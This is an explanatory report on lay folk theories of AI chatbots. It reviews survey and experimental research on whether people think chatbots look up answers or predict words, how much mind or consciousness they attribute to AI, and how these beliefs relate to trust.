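# How the public pictures AI personality and rogue behavior, and how those pictures shape demands for regulation

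## What a folk theory is, and how a chatbot is built

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot run on large language models, which are networks of numbers trained to predict text. Few users have studied how the software works. Most rely on an explanation they have pieced together from their own use, friends and social media. Researchers call this a folk theory, an informal and often unstated account of how a system works that guides how a person uses or judges it. Folk theories of AI may also matter for public policy, since people presumably draw on them when deciding who should answer for a chatbot's mistakes and what the law should require.

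Two people who get the same wrong answer about a medicine from the same chatbot can interpret it differently, depending on how they think the chatbot works. A user who believes that it looks answers up will suspect a bad source or a badly worded question, will trust the next answer more if it comes with a link, and might favor rules about whether advertisers can pay to appear in the results. If the other user believes that the chatbot has moods, the mistake can look like carelessness or spite, and it would be natural for them to ask for rules that keep an unpredictable creature under control.

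The pair is a caricature, but researchers have met people not far from either of them. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use the Copilot chatbot inside a web browser. Most commonly, the students pictured a search engine that summarizes what it finds, and they were wary of the same things they had learned to distrust in search, such as sponsored results. One participant instead treated Copilot as "a conversation, like if there was a person in front of me." People differ even more in how they react to a strange reply. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes findings by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro that people with a computing background or long practice took a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had acted of its own accord and came away with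 a general fear of AI. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative patterns in chatbot replies, reports that users held the model, its designers or themselves responsible depending on how they explained the behavior. Whether blame leads people to prefer particular laws needs separate evidence.

### From thermostats to news feeds

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, asked people in Michigan how their thermostats worked. Kempton called their answers "folk" theories because a social group shares them and learns them from everyday experience or conversation, and "theories" because they use abstractions that apply to similar situations, yield predictions and guide behavior. Specialists instead learn "institutionalized" theories from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

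The interviews revealed two theories of how a thermostat works. People who held the feedback theory thought it was a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. People who held the valve theory thought it worked like a gas pedal, so that the furnace burns harder the further up you turn it. Engineers regard the valve theory as wrong. Kempton estimated, from a few small studies, that a quarter to a half of Americans held at least part of it, and argued that it served them rather well. It correctly predicts that a higher setting uses more fuel, though this happens because a warmer house loses more heat to the outside. The feedback theory, which engineers prefer, could mislead people. One woman's husband reasoned from it that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to make up the lost warmth later. The link between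 people's theories and how they set their thermostats is partly an inference, because the automatic recordings of thermostat settings came from New Jersey houses whose occupants Kempton had not interviewed.

Researchers who study how people use computers returned to the idea after social media companies began sorting what each user saw. Facebook's News Feed shows some posts and leaves others out. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, found that 25 of 40 Facebook users did not know this. These users attributed missing posts to their own hurried scrolling, and participants often assumed that a friend had chosen to exclude them when the feed's ranking had hidden the post. A related study of 40 users, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, collected ten folk theories of the feed and found that people made plans based on them.

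*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, by DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, distinguishes folk theories from mental models, which are something like a working blueprint of a device. A folk theory is less mechanical and can consist of a few guiding beliefs. The paper's 28 interviews suggested that people assemble these beliefs from several sources and differ in how readily they revise them. Earlier work in cognitive science had found that folk theories are often fragmentary and that people care little whether the fragments agree. Beliefs about AI can be inconsistent in the same way. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who seek emotional support from chatbots, describes participants who felt that they were chatting with a friend and also knew that they were using an information-processing system. Someone who ticks "it is just a machine" on a questionnaire may therefore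 still treat the chatbot as company.

Researchers disagree about whose explanations count as "folk". *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) lists four definitions then in use, one of which limits folk theories to non-professionals. Lin (2026) argues instead, in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, that "folk" describes a way of explaining, whoever does it, and that the same researcher can hold both an informal account and a technical one. Several of Lin's examples come from experts. The phrase "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad argument about the scale of language models, the origins of their data and the harms of synthetic text. It became a folk theory when people separated it from that argument and used it as a complete description of what the systems are. Lin's usage suits AI better because, under the narrower one, a survey that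 scores the public against expert opinion would count the experts' slogans as knowledge.

### From training data to reply

Judging any of these theories requires some knowledge of how a chatbot is built. The first stage is pretraining, in which a developer gathers a very large collection of text and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so it is largest when the model treated the actual token as nearly impossible. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty. After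 enough repetitions, the weights hold a compressed, lossy trace of the text rather than a table of ready-made answers, although models can reproduce some famous or boilerplate passages word for word.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, developers make it one by training it on example instructions with good responses, then collecting ratings of its outputs from people or other software and adjusting the weights toward what the raters prefer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, for language ability, then gave it substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant with particular values. The company sets out those values in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which states that its content directly shapes Claude's behavior.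 Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining produced, so Lin objects to picturing it as a removable filter on a neutral core.

After training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the British Museum closes today. The product puts a system prompt before the question. This contains the provider's instructions, perhaps about tone or topics to avoid, which steer the model without changing its weights. The product also adds the conversation so far. All this text together forms the context, and the model can take in only a limited amount at once. An earlier remark affects the answer only while the product keeps it in the context.

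Today's closing time cannot be in the model's weights, so a good product gives the model a search tool. The model writes a query, ordinary software runs it, and the results go into the context as more text for the model to continue from. Copilot worked roughly like this in the browser study, using Microsoft's Bing search engine, and Seymour and colleagues remark that the students' search-engine picture was surprisingly close to the truth. The same picture would be badly wrong for a chatbot without a search tool. When a product lets the model take many such steps, and the tools can run code or act on websites, developers call it an agent.

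A separate program, called an external filter, may check the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are an unusually clear example because Anthropic built both on the same weights and gave Fable 5 additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 except where its safety classifiers, programs that flag risky requests, were triggered. In those cases it scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that harmless requests sometimes triggered the classifiers too. A user whose harmless request was flagged could easily conclude that the model itself was ignorant or timid, when a separate program was the obstacle.

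A chatbot generates its reply one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a decoding rule picks one, the product adds it to the context, and the process repeats. If one candidate has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, a rule that always picks the most likely token will choose the first every time, while a rule that samples will choose the second in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more uneven or more even before sampling.

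### Lin's four distinctions

Lin draws four distinctions, based on how a chatbot is built, that laypeople and experts both tend to blur. The article is a perspective piece without new data, so the value of the distinctions depends on how well they clear up actual confusions.

A finished product's abilities are different from what its model practiced in training. GeneGPT, for example, connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model was still predicting the next token. So even if "it only predicts the next word" is true of the training, we can infer very little from it about what the product can do.

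Lin also separates the learned distribution from any single sample. A screenshot of one rude answer, for example, cannot show whether the chatbot is rude in every second reply or in one out of ten thousand. If the decoding rule samples, the same question can get a different answer later, even if the sources have not changed. Many of the students who used Copilot believed that it would get the same one.

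A chatbot's memory can be stored in the model's weights, in the conversation or outside the model. When a chatbot greets a returning user by name, the product has probably saved the name in a profile and inserted it into the context, and last week's chat has not changed the weights. Depending on its data policy, the provider may also keep logs and use them to train a later model, a possibility that users will miss if they ask only whether the chatbot remembers them.

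The remaining distinction is between competence and agency. A model that writes a convincing love letter has shown that it can write one, but whether it loves or wants anything remains open. Lin also denies that current models have human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, or conscious experience, though this is a position rather than a settled fact. Lin's reasons are that the models have no bodies, do not keep learning during use and lack a stable internal state that would support such understanding. Even if all of this is true, concluding that they have no understanding requires a philosophical premise. Lin is more cautious in the conclusion, conceding that the framework does not settle whether models understand, reason, have agency or deserve moral standing. The distinction does not depend on the denial, because one can treat ability and agency as separate questions and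 leave the second open. A survey respondent who credits a chatbot with some understanding has therefore not necessarily made a factual error.

### How researchers measure lay beliefs

People often don't state their folk theories, so researchers have to draw them out, and the method affects what they find. Closed survey questions, which offer a fixed set of answers, produce percentages that researchers can compare between countries and years, but the answers are sensitive to the wording and order of the questions. Kempton cites an unpublished study by Gentner and Tenney, who asked 43 college students how they would heat a cold house as fast as possible. The share who would set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on earlier questions about similar situations. With so few students, some of that difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to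 rely on one percentage from one question.

Asking people for metaphors avoids handing them a ready-made answer. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) first asked 3,375 people for metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter. In a second study, of 1,547 people, they used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items which tend to go together, and they repeated the analysis with 1,597 more. They found four folk theories, in which the feed was a rational assistant, an uninvited observer, a transparent platform or a company's black box. But researchers then have to interpret the metaphors. A person who calls a chatbot a parrot may mean that it copies its training text, that it understands nothing, or that it talks too much.

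In interviews and focus groups, researchers can ask people what they mean and how they came to think it. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to trace how laypeople build theories of chatbots. They found that people interpret terms like "machine learning", experiment with the chatbot and compare it with familiar objects. A fixed questionnaire would have missed most of this. But long questioning can create the theory researchers are looking for. One of Kempton's informants, who firmly believed in the valve theory, sketched part of a feedback theory during the interview. Seven months later he told Kempton, "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me."

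Randomized experiments are the best way to find out whether one thing causes another. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used videos that introduced language models in different ways, in one case as machines that predict the next word, and measured what mental capacities people then attributed to them. In another experiment, described in In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, participants estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could request one. But the control in experiments tends to make them less realistic. The researchers in the second study generated ChatGPT's advice beforehand, so participants didn't have an open-ended conversation with it. A shift in belief after a few minutes in a study is also weak evidence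 about a theory that someone has built up over a year of daily use.

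## What people think a chatbot does when it answers

Most Americans know what chatbots do, but far fewer know how they arrive at an answer. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults, and 86% correctly said that chatbots write text and answer questions. Searchlight's analysis was mostly about attitudes toward AI, but it also released the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) uses that data to study what people believe a chatbot does to produce an answer.

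| Question | Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| What is the AI doing when it responds? | "looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| | "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| | following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| | a person in the background writes each answer | 6% |
| How does AI learn to write? | it "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles" | 39% |
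| | "programmers wrote down rules for how to write" | 33% |
| | "people typed in answers to millions of questions" | 23% |
| What does "hallucination" mean? | the AI makes things up | 51% |
| | "the AI creates images in its mind" | 21% |
| | too many questions have overwhelmed the system | 18% |

The answers to the first question add up to 100%, so respondents probably had no way to say that they didn't know. They weren't choosing at random, since 45% picked the database and only 6% picked the hidden person. Still, the 28% share for the next-word answer is not much higher than the 25% expected from random choice among four options. The wording may also have put some people off that answer, because someone who has just had a chatbot write a decent cover letter might hesitate to call that guessing.

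Experience with chatbots made no visible difference to what people thought a chatbot does when it answers. Among regular users, 27% chose the answer that it predicts the next word, and 44% chose the answer that it looks up a reply in a database. Frequent users and college graduates did better on how AI learns to write, and Generation Z did best of any age group. One possible reason for the difference between the two questions is that people hear arguments about training data in the news, while nothing on the screen shows them how a chatbot produces a reply.

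At least 11% of respondents knew how AI is trained but not how it produces a reply, since 39% knew that it learns from huge amounts of text and only 28% chose next-word prediction. These answers may not have felt inconsistent to them, because it seems natural that a machine that learned from many books would look things up in them.

The hallucination question is harder to interpret, because it tests whether people know the jargon. Mishra concludes that half the public does not know that AI can make things up. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 about both the word and the behavior. Only 39.7% agreed that they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 53.3% had seen an AI give them a wrong answer that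 sounded real.

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever the content, which could inflate those figures. But that tendency can't explain why 67.6% correctly disagreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, while only 8.6% agreed. The respondents had read a short description of generative AI as a tool that creates new content from learned patterns, which may have helped them a little. Even so, many Americans who would fail a vocabulary test seem to know that chatbots get things wrong. Misconceptions about errors were less common, with 18% believing that a well-written prompt always gets the truth and about 15% that AI makes things up only when someone misuses it.

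### Libraries, readers and go-betweens

A survey answer such as "looking up" can stand for several beliefs. In Li and colleagues' focus groups, laypeople's theories of chatbots covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what it is like, and what users expect from it. The Searchlight questions cover only part of this. The theories also shaped people's strategies for using chatbots.

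People could understandably come to think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. The term "machine learning" can suggest that a chatbot stores each new fact it encounters, although its weights stay fixed during use. A user who asks the same question twice and gets the same reply may conclude that the reply was stored. The most familiar sources of answers, such as encyclopedias and search engines, do supply stored information.

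The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organization, interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news. The interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* quotes one in India who described chatbots as "nothing but a library" that picks up information humans have stored. Many others talked about what a chatbot "knows" or "thinks". Sometimes this was only shorthand, but interviewees often assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and that its answer therefore reflected them accurately.

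This assumption affected what interviewees did. Most took links as a sign of accuracy, and few checked the sources every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Only one interviewee wondered how much each source had contributed to an answer. CNTI gives no percentages because it chose its interviewees for variety, so it cannot tell from them how common these habits are.

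CNTI's own correction is rather rough. It says that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, "not based on reasoning". This infers what a model cannot do from how it works, the kind of inference Lin warns about.

People describe chatbots differently when they watch one use another service. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people in the United States go through most of the steps of booking a New York hotel with two chatbots, then draw where their information went. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used the travel company Expedia through a plugin, an add-on that connects a chatbot to an outside service.

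All 21 participants drew ChatGPT as a go-between that passed their request to Expedia. Nine drew Gemini the same way. Of the other twelve, four drew Gemini as the main actor, exchanging data with Google, four drew it as only an interface to Google, which did the work, and four drew Gemini and Google as the same thing. Twenty of the 21 had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT.

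Wang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how clearly people could picture the process. Expedia's logo showed where the request had gone, while Google Hotels looked like another part of Google. But the paper's table of participants gives reason to doubt this explanation. The nine people who saw Gemini as a go-between pictured both chatbots the same way, yet eight of them worried about Gemini and three about ChatGPT. Something else must explain that gap, perhaps Google's reputation, which some participants brought up, or the fact that ChatGPT gave users a link to finish the booking on Expedia while Gemini appeared to book the room itself.

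The researchers consider all four pictures incomplete or inaccurate, because more parties may hold the data than any participant drew. But the participants were right that when a chatbot queries a hotel service for free rooms, a computer somewhere looks up the answer in a database.

### One question, with and without a search tool

Whether it is wrong to picture a chatbot as a database therefore depends on the product. *GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) surveyed 568 US undergraduates in spring 2024 and asked how likely a chatbot was to correctly name the winner of that year's Super Bowl. Most of the students used ChatGPT-3.5, which had no internet access and whose training data ended before the game. Even so, 44% of its users thought it was likely to give the right answer.

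ChatGPT-3.5 can give a confident answer about the 2024 Super Bowl without any information about the game, because some next token is always the most probable. A database would search for the game, find no record and return nothing, but a language model has no such step. Suppose the reply so far is "The winner was the". The training text contained many sentences about the Kansas City Chiefs, who had won the year before, so the model might give them a probability of 0.3, a few other strong teams 0.1 each, and the remaining teams very little. These numbers are invented for illustration.

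The Chiefs did win in 2024, so the model could have been right by luck. If the user then asked for the score, a lucky guess would be much less likely, and the model might produce something that just looks like a football score. Post-training can make a model more likely to reply that the game is too recent for it, but that reply also comes from the probabilities, not from a failed lookup.

The database picture works fairly well for older and more famous events. A lot of text written before the model's cutoff named the Los Angeles Rams as the winners of the 2022 game, so the model would give that name a probability close to 1, and a user could not tell the result from a lookup. The students judged a question about the 2022 game accurately. The picture misleads people when a subject is so recent, local or obscure that the training text contained little about it. A model working from its weights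 is less reliable about obscure facts than famous ones, while a good database is equally reliable about both.

If the model has a search tool, it can send the query "Super Bowl 2024 winner" to a search engine, which looks up those words in its index, a database in the ordinary sense. With a match report in the context, the model might give the Chiefs a probability of 0.99, though it can still misreport the page, so "the exact answer" remains wrong. But "looking up" now describes a real step in the process, which the supposedly correct survey answer omits.

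Several popular chatbots could already search the web when Tavern Research asked its question, so a respondent with one of them in mind had some reason to choose the database. Many Americans also encounter AI when they search the web. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). Pew's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that about half used chatbots.

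Some of the other "wrong" answers also contain a little truth. The 23% who thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions were close to describing the part of post-training that uses example responses, though they were wrong if they thought the chatbot stores those responses and hands them out. The script answer also has some basis, since a product may show a stock message when an external filter blocks a request.

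CNTI's interviewees ran into errors that are easy to understand if a chatbot is pictured as a database. One asked about upcoming college football games and received last year's schedule. Another noticed that all the articles linked in an answer dated from early 2024. They sensibly treated these as outdated results and tried again with a more specific prompt, as one would with a search engine. But they noticed the problem only because they already knew the topic. The database picture is much less helpful when a chatbot links to a current page but misstates its contents, because a database normally returns what it stores unchanged.

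### Does the database picture make people too trusting?

Mishra argues that people who imagine that a chatbot looks up verified facts are likely to trust it more than they should, and that this misconception may be at the root of many problems with AI misinformation. This is plausible, but Mishra does not compare how much trust these people and the other respondents placed in AI. The survey figures also give a reason to be cautious about the argument. Of the respondents, 72% chose a wrong account of how a chatbot answers and 51% knew what hallucination means, so at least 23% misunderstood the mechanism but still knew about hallucination.

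In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), only 21% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, while 76% said some of the time or hardly ever. Yet 51% used AI for research. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is unreliable and then copy its answer into an email. CNTI's interviewees checked answers mainly when they contradicted what the interviewees already believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences, so they could easily miss errors that sounded right and seemed unimportant.

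People can also trust chatbots too little. In *Error Imaginations*, Knor (2025) held two focus groups with 24 German university students and showed them mock chatbot replies to political questions, including some with factual errors and some refusals to answer. Most of the students had never used a chatbot for political information. They feared that it would manipulate them without their noticing, so they avoided it, and they expected its errors to change other people's beliefs directly. Knor points out that people who stay away have no chance to find out how often the errors occur. The study is a small pilot, but it describes a group whose beliefs, if mistaken, lead them to use chatbots too little rather than trust them too much.

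Rismanchian and colleagues come closer to testing the link. In a survey, they asked students 14 questions about how generative AI works and had them rate how likely a chatbot was to succeed at each of 17 tasks. The researchers ran each task five times on ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini and averaged the results on a five-point scale. They counted a student's rating as an overestimate if it was more than one point above that average. Students overestimated the chatbots more often than they underestimated them, and those who knew more about generative AI overestimated less.

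The finding fits Mishra's argument, but it is a correlation, and students who follow AI closely may simply have seen more failures. The knowledge questions also covered bias, refusals and chess, so the score does not measure only the belief in a database. Averaging across the three chatbots could also misclassify accurate students, since someone who used GPT-4 and correctly expected it to succeed would count as overestimating if the other two failed. The researchers defend the average by noting that users of different chatbots gave significantly different ratings on only four of the 17 tasks. This shows that the students expected much the same from every chatbot, but not that the chatbots performed alike.

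*Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites controlled experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they supported the answer weakly. The second result matches what CNTI found. It suggests that links can make people trust an answer too much whatever they believe about how chatbots work, even if they understand next-word prediction.

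How often this trust is misplaced also matters. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues state their finding in the title of their 2025 paper, *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. If people learn as much from a chatbot as from searching the web themselves, then treating it like a search engine does little harm when they want to learn about politics, even if they are wrong about how it works.

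To test Mishra's claim directly, researchers could randomly assign people to learn either that a chatbot looks up its answers or that it predicts words, then ask both groups to judge true and false answers, with and without links. They would have to count the true answers people reject as well as the false ones they accept, because learning that a chatbot predicts words might make people suspicious of everything it tells them without making them better at telling which answers are wrong.

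## How much of a mind people see in AI, and what changes their view

People may suspect that a chatbot is aware of something, whether they think it looks up its answers or predicts words. The share who do depends heavily on the question they are asked. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 US adults for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024) and found that about two thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. People who used it more often were more likely to do so. Colombatto said in a University of Waterloo announcement that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

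The survey's scale gives that remark little support. It ran from 1 (ChatGPT clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does). A third of the respondents chose 1, and the "two thirds" are everyone else, including anyone who chose 2. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) used the same scale with 410 US adults in the summer of 2024, and 43% chose 1. The median was 6, so at least half the respondents chose 6 or lower, while a minority with much higher ratings pulled the mean up to 21.5.

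It is also hard to know what a 6 means. The labels at both ends of the scale contain the word "clearly", so a respondent who chose 6 could mean that ChatGPT has a very faint inner life or that it almost certainly has none, neither of which is a yes.

A direct question produces a much lower figure. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the research organization Sentience Institute began in 2021. In 2023, one in five US adults believed that some existing AI was sentient, meaning roughly that it could have feelings or other experiences. This claim should be easier to accept than one about ChatGPT, since any sentient AI system would make it true. Colombatto and Fleming also collected their data in 2023, so the date can't explain the gap. People may react differently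 to the words "sentient" and "conscious", but most of the gap probably comes from the form of the question, because AIMS respondents had to commit to an answer, while a 100-point scale lets people hedge.

The median AIMS respondent expected sentient AI within five years, but the question, as printed in Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, begins "If you had to guess", which prompts even people who have no idea to give a number. The report also counts "somewhat agree" as agreement and leaves out people with no opinion, so its agreement figures overstate how many Americans hold a firm view.

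People also see more intelligence than feeling in AI, a difference that a single question about consciousness doesn't capture. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten kinds of experience, such as fear, hope and guilt. The average was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants' ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness were more closely related to their ratings of its experience than of its intelligence.

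The split also showed up in behavior. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. (The answers came from earlier participants and were right about 62% of the time.) People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more of its advice, but those who rated it as more conscious did not. The correlation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking was slightly negative, at −0.10, and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. Yet people who saw ChatGPT as more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general, with a correlation of 0.25. Asking only about trust might therefore have led a researcher to conclude, wrongly for this task, that seeing consciousness in AI makes people follow its advice.

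### Do people mean it, and are they wrong?

People can talk about a chatbot's mind without believing that it has one. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review that found users consistently ascribing beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. This way of talking is useful. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) sets out the argument that we can predict how ChatGPT will respond to a request by thinking of it as a helpful, honest assistant with matching beliefs and goals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that such predictions work for human beings because beliefs and desires really exist. One could argue the same for chatbots, or one could treat the talk as shorthand, as when a chess player says that the computer wants to trade queens. A rating scale can't easily distinguish people who think a chatbot really has beliefs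 and desires from people who are using shorthand.

It is also unclear whether people who sincerely attribute consciousness to AI are wrong. Colombatto says that most experts deny that current AI could be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that the experts do not know, and that near-term AI consciousness may be impossible but is not obviously so. Part of the argument rests on experts' own proposals. Global workspace theory, probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its processes. In 2017 the theory's leading advocate, Stanislas Dehaene, and two collaborators argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

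Gurnee and colleagues reported finding a structure resembling a global workspace in the middle layers of a language model. In a commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close parallels with the human workspace and write that the machine "approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing". They also stress that key differences remain, including in anatomy and sense of self. A survey respondent who gives ChatGPT a low number above 1 may be leaving room for doubt, as some of the experts do.

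### Twelve months of metaphors

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, took a less direct approach, asking Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and analyzed 11,790 metaphors after removing 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own. Software grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers then merged these groups by hand into 20.

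| Change over the period | Metaphors and their share of responses |
|---|---|
| More common | assistant (8%), robot (8%), child (4%), teacher (3%), friend (2%), god (1%) |
| Less common | search engine (9%), computer (7%), mirror (4%), synthesizer (3%) |
| Other | tool (10%), brain (10%), library (5%), shaper of the future (5%), genie (4%), life form (2%), animal (2%), unexplored realm (2%), folklore character (1%), thief (0.5%) |

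To score how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI". The score is log[(*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it)], where *P* is the probability the model assigns to each word. A score above zero means that a human pronoun fits better than "it". For "AI is a teacher", the model assigns a higher probability to "he is a teacher" than to "it is a teacher", so the metaphor counts as human-like. To score warmth, they measured how close each metaphor's meaning was to words that people associate with warmth rather than coldness.

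By these measures, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period and warmth by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. The rise in warmth may be small in absolute terms. Scores range from −1 to 1, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.14 would already be an increase of 40%.

The pronoun method also depends largely on the noun a person chooses, and people can use a human noun for AI without thinking it has a human mind. Companies sell chatbots as assistants, so someone who writes "assistant" may just be naming the product. One participant compared AI to a genius friend "who doesn't have a high emotional capacity", and another compared it to a robot that tries to think but "has no feelings".

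Other evidence about trends is mixed. In Sentience Institute's surveys, Americans saw more mind in existing AI in 2023 than in 2021, before ChatGPT. For example, they rated it as more capable of thinking analytically. But only nine of 93 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance would produce four or five at the usual 5% threshold without correction for multiple comparisons. In the studies by Colombatto and colleagues, the share of people who denied outright that ChatGPT was conscious grew from 33% in 2023 to 43% in 2024, during much the same period that the metaphors became more human. The advice task added to the second study probably doesn't explain the growth, because people who did the task first did not give lower ratings than the others. Perhaps people became more willing to compare AI with a person while also becoming more certain that it isn't one.

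Cheng and colleagues also tested how well the metaphors predict trust in AI. Demographics, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphor groups explained another 3%, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6%, for a total of 21%. The same factors explained 18% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. They call this strong prediction. It is respectable for one sentence of free text, but nearly four fifths of the variation in trust remains unexplained.

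The warmth and competence implied by people's metaphors for AI predicted trust better than human-likeness did. Women used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, while older people used more human-like metaphors than younger people and trusted it more. The researchers say they can't draw causal conclusions because each person answered only once. Someone might trust AI because they think of it as a teacher, or call it a teacher because it has already taught them something.

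### Five minutes of video

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 US adults without specialist knowledge in November 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group of 118 watched no video. The others watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines (116 people), tools (116) or companions (117). The groups add up to 467, and the paper does not explain the difference. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction and short account of how models learn from data. The machine video then explained how models generate text, the tool video covered what they are good for, and the companion video described them as possible social partners with intentions of their own.

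Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 in the other groups combined. Companion viewers gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47), and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were not merely repeating what they had heard. Even companion viewers rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

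Compared with no video, the machine and tool videos did not reduce how much of a mind people saw in AI, perhaps because they saw little of one to begin with. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings. The companion video made models seem more human-like, but its viewers trusted the models' output less than those who had seen the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). Like the advice task, this suggests that people can see more of a mind in AI without relying on it more.

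Chen and colleagues tested reliance directly in August 2025, with 604 new participants in four groups of 150 to 152. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions after reading replies from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One contradictory reply stated that visitors can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there is completely banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time in every group, and the differences between groups were not significant.

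The machine video did lower agreement when Theta contradicted itself. Across all participants, agreement was 85% for consistent replies and 62% for contradictory ones. Among those who had seen the machine video, it was 87% and 57%. This lends some support to Mishra's argument that people who understand how a chatbot answers would trust it more sensibly, but only for replies with a visible fault. The analysis did not test whether the video helped with the more useful skill of rejecting wrong replies that were coherent.

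The companion video again raised people's ratings of AI's mental capacities in the second sample. But overall ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in the first study to 5.22 in the second, on the five capacities that both measured, while ratings of emotional capacities barely changed. The researchers suggest this may be because people had become more familiar with the technology. They had also changed how they screened participants, so the two samples may not be strictly comparable.

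Reading Theta's replies also lowered people's ratings of cognitive capacities. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who did the questions first gave an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't yet done them. The tool group showed a similar drop. This is unsurprising, since half of Theta's replies made no sense, but it complicates the finding that frequent ChatGPT users are more likely to call it conscious. Colombatto took that correlation to show that conversation alone can lead people to see a mind. It could equally be that people who are inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT enjoy talking to it more.

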